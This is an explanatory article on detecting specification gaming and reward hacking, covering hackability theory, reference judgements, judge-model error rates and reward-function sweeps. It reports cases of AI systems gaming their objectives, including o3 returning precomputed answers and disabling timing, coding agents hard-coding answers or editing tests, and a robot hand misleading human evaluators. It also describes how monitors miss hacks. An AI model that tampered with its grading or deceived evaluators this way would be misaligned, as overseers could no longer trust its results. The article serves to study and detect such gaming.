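# Detecting specification gaming by systematically probing AI objectives

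## Proxies, their optima and what can be probed

Specification gaming by an artificial intelligence (AI) system is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). By then, these researchers at the AI company DeepMind had collected around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. When the written objective is a reward, a number that a learning system receives for what it does, researchers often call the same behaviour reward hacking.

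Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they optimise something easier to measure. Sometimes they discover the gap between the two only when a trained system does something strange. A tester can also look for this gap deliberately, which is easier with names for the parts of the problem.

### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an experiment in which the company's researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Most people think the goal of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the points would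 reflect the informal goal, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

The program found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way round the track and never finished the race. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores, and higher than any score possible by completing the course normally.

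The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the boat, it was finishing the race fast. The proxy is the score that training optimises instead, which for the boat was the game's points. A proxy can also be a hand-written reward function, a suite of software tests, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained on human preferences to score outputs. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or outputs, such as how to steer given what is on the screen. The proxy optimum is the behaviour that scores highest on the proxy. An exploit is a specific, repeatable way of raising the proxy score without serving the true objective, such as the lagoon loop.

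The loop outscores any normal race, so a normal race cannot be the proxy optimum, and there is no reason to expect more training on the same points to bring the boat back to the course. OpenAI did not establish that the loop itself is the optimum, and a better loop may well exist. Krakovna and colleagues trace the failure to reward shaping, which gives a learner some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form (potential-based).

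### Goodhart's law

The general problem has an older name, Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use exams as an illustration. Marks normally track what students know, but students under enough pressure to get good marks may also cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge. In their account, optimising a proxy improves the true objective up to a critical point, then makes it worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates several mechanisms behind the law. In the mildest, the proxy is an imperfect guide, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. In another, called extremal,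 optimisation moves a system outside the range in which proxy and goal were correlated, and behaviour changes sharply in ways that are harder to anticipate from ordinary data.

Goodhart's law has exceptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the proxy as the goal plus an error and examines what happens to the goal as cases are selected for ever higher proxy scores. If goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising without limit. With an independent error of half the goal's variance, each extra point of proxy raises the expected goal by about two thirds of a point. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases still falls to zero, so a tester who watched only the correlation would raise a false alarm. In another example, the error has a heavy tail (extreme values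 are fairly common) and large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal. There, the expected goal falls to zero as the proxy rises. Whether optimisation does harm therefore depends on how the error behaves at extreme scores, where there is usually the least data.

### Hackable and unhackable pairs

One could hope to avoid all this by choosing a proxy that never misleads. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made that hope precise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. A true reward and a proxy reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

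$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

If no such two policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, meaning that no change of policy raises the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. A change may still raise one return and leave the other the same. The definition does not depend on the route training takes from one policy to another, because nobody can predict that route well.

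Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, 1 to 0, but lower on the true reward, 1 to 2. This proxy is therefore hackable. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is still incomplete but is unhackable, because no two of the eight possible combinations of rooms are ranked in opposite orders by the proxy and the true reward.

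Once the robot can act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Cleaning only the attic gives 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower. Neither reward has changed, but there are now more policies to compare.

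This is a small case of the main theorem. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with every small variation on it), a pair of rewards is unhackable on that set only if one reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or both rewards rank all the policies identically. The theorem applies to the set of all stochastic policies, those that may choose actions at random, because it contains an open set. The theorem still applies if bad policies are discarded, since the set of policies that score within any fixed margin of the best also contains an open set, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies.

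The reason is geometric. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the matching reward. Karwowski and colleagues describe the policies as filling a flat-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies, with each reward function as a direction across it. With two states and two actions, the solid is a flat patch that can be drawn on paper.

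Suppose the proxy return on this patch rises towards the north and the true return towards the north-east. A step to the west-northwest then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ. If $a$ and $b$ are arrows of length 1 pointing along the proxy and the true reward, with an angle $\theta$ between them, the step $a - b$ changes the proxy return in proportion to $1 - \cos\theta$, which is positive, and the true return in proportion to $\cos\theta - 1$, which is negative. There is room for a small step of this kind anywhere inside the solid. A better proxy narrows the range of harmful directions, but some remain unless the arrows coincide. At an angle of 45 degrees, one direction in eight is harmful, and at 10 degrees, one in 36. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, reach the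 same theorem by comparing the gradients of the two returns, the directions in which each rises fastest.

The conclusion changes for a finite set of policies, because there are gaps between the points. If a proxy starts equal to the true reward and its arrow swings gradually away, its ranking of the policies stays the same until two of them tie. At that tie, the proxy has lost a distinction but reversed none, so the two rewards are unhackable but not equivalent. Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has such a proxy on any finite set of policies that do not all have the same visit counts. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the theorem also requires that the visit counts not all lie on a single line, because then a tie between two policies would be a tie between all of them. This condition is easily met in practice.

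Real systems fall between these cases. A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, but if it has fewer weights than its environment has states, the policies it can represent do not include every small variation on any of them. Skalse and colleagues give one infinite set of policies of this kind on which a proxy is safe and another on which a similar proxy is not. They still judge learned rewards to be almost certainly hackable. That seems right, since a proxy is unlikely to avoid every reversal across so many policies, but the theorem does not settle the question for large networks.

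### From existence to reach

A hackable pair need not lead to hacking. The definition counts reversals of any size, including ones too small to matter. It also counts excellent policies that happen to score badly on the proxy, even if the learner is very unlikely to find them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. Whether hacking occurs also depends on the learner's route. On the map, a learner that climbs due north also gains on the true objective, because north and north-east are less than 90 degrees apart. When it reaches the edge of the patch, it has to follow the edge. If the edge runs west-northwest, the proxy keeps rising but the true return starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall in Goodhart's law this way, and they saw such a fall in only about a fifth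 of their randomly generated experiments.

Other definitions set a higher bar. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues that covers proxies correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a system with what would happen if nobody deployed it. A policy can fall well short of the best possible and still beat that baseline.

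Nobody can guarantee in general that a proxy has no exploits, so it is more useful to ask which exploits a given system can reach, given its training and the situations it will actually meet, and how much damage they do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes proxies for language models as compressing many qualities into one score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same mark. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that an optimised agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality its evaluation leaves out. The proof rests on five assumptions, including limited resources and an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality. How far the result carries over to a real system depends on how well those assumptions fit, but it suggests starting with whatever the proxy leaves unmeasured.

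### What a probe can vary

A probe is a deliberate test that changes something and checks whether high proxy scores go with bad results, where "bad" comes from a reference judgement, some measure independent of the proxy. There are four things a tester can change:

- The objective. The tester keeps the environment, swaps in different rewards, and trains on each. For the boat, this could mean adding points for completed laps and seeing whether the lagoon still pays.
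- The optimisation pressure, or how hard training or search pushes on the proxy. Longer training, larger models, more samples and stronger search all raise it. Karwowski and colleagues control it with a bonus for acting randomly: with a very large bonus the policy is close to pure chance, and as the bonus shrinks to nothing the policy approaches the proxy optimum. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so a clean result at low pressure is weak evidence about high pressure.
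- The situation or input. The tester takes a trained policy as it is and gives it new race tracks, prompts or tasks, including ones where cheating is easy. If the situations are simulated, the simulator is a further source of error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues proved that a simulator whose dynamics lead to a different ranking of policies from the real environment's must, on any set containing an open set, put some worse policy ahead of a better one, even if the reward is perfect.
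- The output. Here the tester needs no trained policy at all. One can write a fabricated proof, or generate thousands of them, and submit them to the reward model to see what they score.

The tester's access to the proxy limits how they can search. A tester who can see only scores has to submit many candidates and learn from the score each one gets. This works on any proxy, including a video game's points or a test suite. With access to weights and gradients, the tester can calculate how each small change to an input would change the score, and use this to move directly towards high-scoring outputs. That requires a differentiable proxy, such as a reward model, and an owner willing to share its weights.

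## Deciding which high-scoring results count as gaming

Any search for gaming turns up results with high proxy scores, but the scores alone don't show which results are bad. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that circles a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the race looks like an excellent racer in a log of points. A probe's reference judgement therefore has to be independent of the proxy. If a reward model overrates fabricated proofs, rerunning it on the proofs it scored highest will give the fabricated ones high scores again.

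The standard for what counts as gaming can decide an evaluation's result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The estimate was about 11.3 hours with cheating runs scored as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them scored as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

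### Where a reference judgement can come from

The best reference for judging a high score is an exact measure of the true objective. Such a measure exists in toy tasks where the designers wrote the objective down, such as the cleaning robot's three rooms, and in a few real tasks with an answer key. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on a reward from several evaluator models. Late in training, the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong. Without the answer key, this would have looked like steady progress. Most tasks have no answer key, and even in those that do, a correct final answer can follow from invalid working.

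Hidden tests are the nearest equivalent for software. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 programming-contest problems, with test files that the agents could read and edit, and held back 30 percent of the tests (at most ten per problem). A program that has only memorised the visible answers should fail the hidden tests, which need almost no resources to run. Across three commercial agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics that solved only part of the problem, but the other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

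Some bad programs also pass the hidden tests. In three cases, a heuristic from Anthropic's Claude Code passed both the visible and hidden tests because the whole suite had few test cases that would break it. Hidden tests taken from the same suite as the visible tests share their gaps. Some agents also hard-coded answers and still failed the visible tests, so a tester who examines only high scorers will miss failed attempts at gaming.

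Human reviewers can consider things that no test covers, but they are slow. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the answer that the grading code had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. In less obvious cases, only someone who knows the field can tell a clever optimisation from a brittle hack. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Reward Hacking Detection*, independent verification may take as many resources as the original task. Reviewers also make mistakes that a learner can exploit. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so human evaluators thought it was grasping the object.

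METR saved its reviewers' time by filtering runs before they reviewed them. On one set of runs, inspecting unusually high scores turned up three hacks and a monitoring model turned up four. Two hacks were in both groups, so the filters found five in all. If the two filters missed cases independently, a standard estimate of the total number of hacks, including any that both missed, is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. If they tended to miss the same cases, the total was probably higher. The numbers here are tiny, but the method is useful whenever a tester has two filters and doesn't know which runs actually contain hacks.

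A judge model, usually a language model that reads the task and the output, is much cheaper than a person. On Gabor and colleagues' clearly specified problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases, but the comparison included only 12 of them. The reviewers also mostly read submissions that an automatic method had already flagged, so a hack that escaped every method would not have counted as a miss. Some tasks are also harder to judge than others. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judge models agreed on 93.6 percent of 1,258 runs, but on only 86.4 percent of runs where the agent had to build a classifier from data with no signal in it. In those runs, the evidence of hacking was in the agent's sequence of actions, not in any visible piece of code.

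Judges can agree and still be wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because a judge that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct. Using a stronger judge does not reliably solve this, because more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

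The last option is to score each output with several reward models and treat disagreement as a warning. This needs no labels, and it works when only one of the models scores an output too highly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that training against a group of five reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. About 8 percent of the answers in their human preference data contained lists. After this training, about half of the assistant's answers did, because all the reward models gave lists higher scores. Summaries doubled in length because the models all gave longer ones higher scores too.

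Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges give a proof 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. The proof may deserve an 8, with the judges varying a little, or it may deserve a 3, with each judge overrating it by about five points. The scores are the same in both cases, so the tester needs an outside measure of quality to tell them apart.

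### Unexpected solutions

A result can be strange and still be what the designers wanted. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played move 37, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The robot arm that flipped the red block instead of stacking it also found a solution nobody had intended. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to distinguish them.

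These two are still easy to tell apart, because someone can check each result against the true objective. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, and the rules determine who has won, so a legal move that helps to win the game is not gaming, however odd it looks. For the stacking task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to be aligned with the top of the blue block. The flipped block fails both conditions. A surprising result is worth inspecting, but surprise alone doesn't show that it is gaming.

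Testers should write down conditions like these before they search, so that an impressive result doesn't influence the standard. When the conditions don't settle a case, a tester can alter the task slightly, as the Alan Turing Institute recommends, or edit a single feature of the output and see whether the score changes. For example, a fast sorting program should stay fast on new lists, while one that has stored the expected answers will fail.

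Some cases are hard to classify because the intention is unclear. Nine of Gabor and colleagues' problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The three agents hard-coded answers on 22 to 44 percent of these, compared with at most 2.1 percent of the other problems. An agent that corrects such a test so that it accepts every valid answer has tampered with its own grading, but its user might welcome the change. When a model tried to read an answer file that did not exist, METR counted the run as reward hacking but acknowledged that this was debatable. It makes sense to label such cases separately and report results with and without them.

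### Checking a reward function on paper

A reference judgement takes almost no effort when the tester chooses cases whose proper ranking is obvious. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. The checks need no new training run, although the fourth starts from behaviour already seen in a trained system.

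| Check | What goes wrong | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, for example by penalising lane changes |
| 2. Mismatched preferences | The reward ranks two trajectories the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse | All 9 rewards tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
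| 4. Learnable loophole | The reward encourages a bad habit seen in a trained system | A racing car kept to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing attribute | The reward ignores something that matters | All 10 rewards lacked at least one attribute |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | Separate penalties for collisions and repairs both count damage to the car |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the trained system behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
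| 8. Incomplete description | The designers leave part of the problem unstated, such as when an episode ends | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first five checks reveals a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

The second check is the most useful for a tester, because it takes a few lines of arithmetic. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. One of the rewards they examined comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre travelled and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts up to 2 points for leaving the lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, with a crash at 60 km/h, the returns are

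$$G(\text{crash}) = 500 + 0.05 \times 60 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501, \qquad G(\text{parked}) = 0.$$

The car therefore earns far more reward for crashing than for staying parked. Completing the trip earns the most, at 1,003 points, so a car that maximizes the proxy reward would not crash. The fault matters for a car that cannot yet drive reliably, because setting off still earns more than staying parked.

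An extra collision penalty of 1,000 points would correct the ranking, since the crash would then return −499. The third check shows why this is still far too lenient. Let $p$ be the chance of completing the trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, if every failed trip ends in the halfway crash. Then

$$0 = 1003\,p - 499\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p \approx 0.33$. The corrected reward would favour driving even if the car crashed on almost two trips out of three, or about once per kilometre. The strictest of the nine published rewards was about this lenient. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, it would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. For the CARLA reward to demand even that teenager's standard, the collision penalty would have to be about two million points.

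Such a large penalty could teach a learner never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A more basic limit is that these checks find only the faults someone thinks to look for. Two of the nine rewards, for example, ranked the crash correctly but failed the check on risk.

### When gaming is rare

Most probes produce too many outputs for anyone to read them all, so a judge has to pick out suspects. Suppose that 1 percent of outputs are gaming and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on both gaming and honest outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are gaming, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 honest outputs, which is 495. The share of flagged outputs that are really gaming is

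$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%.$$

A tester who counted every flag as gaming would report 590 cases instead of 100. Catching every real case would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 17 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would raise it to 66 percent. The share also depends on how common gaming is among the outputs being judged. If a search for high scores produces a batch in which 20 percent are gaming, 83 percent of the original judge's flags are correct.

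METR ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. Its monitor, which had caught 95 percent of known hacks by other models, flagged 27 of 385 runs. Human reviewers confirmed hacks in only 14 of them, about half of the flagged runs and nearly 4 percent of all runs. If only 1 percent of runs had been hacks, about one flag in five would have been right at the same error rates.

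METR's reviewers, who acted as a second check, had to read only 27 runs. A second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the errors of different judge models picking the better of two answers. It averaged 0.21 among ten judges built on small open models and was 0.56 among three leading models from different companies. The table applies these correlations to the 10,000 outputs, counting an output as gaming only if two judges, each right 95 percent of the time, both flag it.

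| Checks | Gaming outputs flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Share that are gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two judges, correlation 0.21 | 91 | 124 | 42% |
| Two judges, correlation 0.56 | 93 | 288 | 24% |

Judges might share more or fewer errors when they look for gaming than when they compare answers, so the last two rows are only illustrations. They still suggest that adding a second leading language model may help little. A different kind of automatic judge may not be independent either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and decision models. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge model. For code, that could mean running new tests on whatever a judge flags,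 then having a person read the cases where the tests and the judge disagree.

Requiring two flags also misses more gaming outputs, about 10 in 100 instead of 5 if the errors are independent. This matters if the tester later wants to treat a clean result as evidence of safety. Checking a random sample of the unflagged outputs is a poor way to find the missed cases when gaming is this rare. After the first judge, only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged outputs are gaming, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 1,900, on average, to find one.

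## Sampling reward functions in small environments

Some environments are small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly. In these, a tester can usually write down the true objective too, and measure every policy against it without a judge. The tester can then try thousands of proxies and see which of them pay for gaming. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the reward with a few adjustable numbers, such as points per finish and points per target.
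2. Choose which values to try, either on a regular grid or by drawing them at random from some distribution.
3. For each choice, compute the policy that collects the most reward. A standard method is value iteration, which estimates how much reward an agent can still collect from each state, then keeps updating each estimate from those of the states it can reach next until the numbers settle.
4. Score that policy on the true objective. If several policies tie for the most reward, score the worst of them, since training could produce any of them.
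5. Map the results, marking which values lead to good behaviour and which to gaming.

The third step is the main reason to work with small environments. A trained agent may behave well only because it failed to find an exploit. The computed policy is optimal for the proxy reward, so if it behaves well, no exploit in that environment scores higher.

### A boat race with two numbers

Consider a simplified CoastRunners race, with made-up numbers. The reward is $a$ points for finishing plus $b$ points for each target. A boat that goes straight to the finish hits 10 targets on the way. A boat that circles in the lagoon hits 60 before time runs out but never finishes. Their returns are

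$$G(\text{finish}) = a + 10b, \qquad G(\text{loop}) = 60b,$$

so looping wins whenever $a < 50b$. The true objective is to finish the race, so all these weightings fail.

The share of weightings that fail depends heavily on how the tester draws them, so it can be a misleading summary of the sweep.

| How the tester draws the weights | Share that favour looping |
|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ uniform from 0 to 100 | 99% |
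| $a$ and $b$ log-uniform from 0.01 to 100 | 83% |
| $a$ uniform from 0 to 1,000, $b$ uniform from 0 to 10 | 25% |

In the first row, the possible weightings fill a square with sides of 100. Finishing wins only in a triangle along one edge, 100 long and 2 high, which is 1 percent of the area. A log-uniform draw gives each factor of ten the same chance, so a value between 0.01 and 0.1 is as likely as one between 10 and 100. This produces many more weightings in which a finish is worth far more than a target. The third row might suit a designer who already thinks a finish should be worth about 100 targets.

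None of these percentages is the chance that a real designer would get the reward wrong, and drawing more samples wouldn't change that. A thousand draws would estimate the 83 percent figure to within about 2 percentage points, but the result ranges from 25 to 99 percent depending on the choice of distribution.

The border at $a = 50b$ is the same in all three rows, so it is a better thing to report. Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters, because doubling both doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged. The tester can therefore sweep the ratio alone and see how close the designer's reward is to the border. On this course, a reward of 100 points for a finish and 1 per target would be safe by a factor of two. If the targets reappeared twice as fast, so that a looping boat hit 120 of them, the border would move to $a = 110b$ and the same reward would fail.

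### The Hungry Thirsty experiments

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, ran a much larger sweep in a grid environment called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of the grid and water is in another, and walls block some moves. On each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The true objective is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

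The reward function has four adjustable numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each number takes one of nine values between −1 and 1. The researchers removed reward functions that gave the agent an obvious incentive to stay at the water, which left 5,196.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on all of these reward functions instead of computing the best policies. The agents used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from experience how much each action is worth in each state. The researchers ranked the reward functions by the total number of training steps the agents spent without hunger. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the reward functions again.

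The new rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones. Changing the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts, gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. Leaving ties aside, two rankings with a correlation of 0.12 put only 56 percent of pairs of reward functions in the same order.

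One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 400,000 steps of training, agents averaged between 87,000 and 102,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, and between 5,000 and 20,000 when it was 0.99.

These results have two possible causes, which a tester should distinguish. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. At 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90 percent of its value, but at 0.5 it keeps only about 0.1 percent, so an agent gains little by walking to distant food. The learning rate affects only how quickly and reliably an agent finds the best policy. Because the score covers the whole of training, a good reward function can rank low if agents learn from it slowly. A sweep that trains agents therefore mixes faults in the reward with difficulties in learning. Computing the best policy directly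 isolates the faults in the reward, but the tester still has to choose a discount factor first and should use the one the real system will have.

Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions that people had written. The algorithms' rankings of these functions were again mostly unrelated, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. The function with the largest gap scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. When the researchers ran it 30 more times, the gap shrank but remained statistically significant. Some shrinkage is normal when the most extreme of many noisy results is rerun, so a tester should rerun the most striking results of a sweep before reporting them.

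### Rewards that practitioners wrote

The 107 reward functions came from a study of 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. They knew the true objective and could win a bonus if their agent did well on it. To check a submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed its best policy with value iteration, then tested whether that policy avoided hunger as well as one computed from the true objective. They repeated this for all 12 ways of placing the food and water.

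Of the rewards that practitioners submitted, 83 percent passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent passed when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. This reward function works when the food is three steps from the water, but when the food is nine steps away, the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry. By a rough calculation that ignores discounting, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages about 0.45 points a step. An agent that leaves to find food becomes thirsty after ten steps on average. If the food is nine steps away, the agent often has to turn back before it arrives, and it averages about 0.4 points a step. If the food is three steps away, it spends much more of its time eating and averages over 0.6.

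Most participants made the same kind of mistake. 83 percent chose their rewards by rating how good each state was, as this participant seems to have done. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, so that a modest reward for an intermediate state can be worth more than the goal if the agent can collect it indefinitely. Participants also didn't need to reward intermediate states, because any of the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97 percent added something else.

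The study covers one small environment, and an hour is less time than most designers would spend. Its results still help a tester choose which rewards to sample. Placing random numbers on a grid produces many rewards that nobody would write, whereas rewards for intermediate states are common and risky. A sweep can concentrate on these, using layouts where the goal is far from the intermediate state.

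### Why policies jump

The boat's behaviour changes suddenly at the border. At $a = 51b$ the best policy is to finish, and at $a = 49b$ it is to loop. A mix of the two is optimal only at the exact tie.

The same thing happens in larger environments because of the geometry of policies. Karwowski and colleagues describe policies as points in a polytope, a flat-sided solid. The best policy is the point furthest in the reward's direction, and some corner is always among the furthest points. If the direction changes slightly, the same corner usually stays furthest. If it keeps changing, another corner eventually becomes equally far, and the next small change moves the best policy there. The new corner may be far from the old one and have a very different true return. In their example with two states and two actions, a proxy close to the true reward leads to one corner, and a slightly more distant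 proxy leads to another with a lower true return.

If the same policy is best for two reward functions, a tester doesn't need to sample between them, which can save a lot of work. That policy is also best for every weighted average of the two, because its return on the average is the weighted average of its returns, and no other policy does better on either reward function. Extra samples are useful between neighbouring grid points with different best policies, because the best policy changes at least once between them. The shortcut works only if the environment and discount factor stay fixed and the tester has computed the best policies exactly.

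Karwowski and colleagues used a different sampling scheme to find out how often optimising a proxy does harm. They generated grids, trees, cliff-edge walks and random environments with up to 512 states. In each, they drew a true reward $R_0$ and another reward $R_1$ at random, then built ten proxies by mixing them:

$$R_t = (1-t)\,R_0 + t\,R_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t = 0$ the proxy is the true reward, and at $t = 1$ it is unrelated to the true reward. The proxy mixes the true reward $R_0$ with a random reward $R_1$ because independent random rewards with many components are nearly always close to perpendicular, so without mixing, almost every proxy would be about equally bad. If $R_0$ and $R_1$ are perpendicular and equally long, a mixture with $t = 0.1$ is about 6 degrees from the true reward, and one with $t = 0.5$ is 45 degrees away.

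They then raised the optimisation pressure on each proxy in small steps and recorded the true reward. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. This figure also depends on the sampling, since adding more proxies near $t = 0$ would lower it. It includes falls of any size but leaves out proxies on which the true reward rises a little and then levels off far below what is possible. A tester who cares about those can find them by recording the final true return as well as any fall.

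The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimising the proxy, before the true reward starts to fall. The rule requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues proved that no true reward within that angle can be falling while the proxy return rises, per unit of change in behaviour, by more than $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In their experiments, stopping at that slope prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also fails if the true reward is further from the proxy than the designers believed.

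### Sampling only plausible objectives

Ideally, a tester would draw candidate objectives in proportion to how likely each is to be what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this by treating the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the true objective, and assuming that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they had in mind.

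Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps a robot takes on grass and on dirt. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote and $w$ a candidate for the weights they really want. The probability of the candidate, given what the designer wrote, is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

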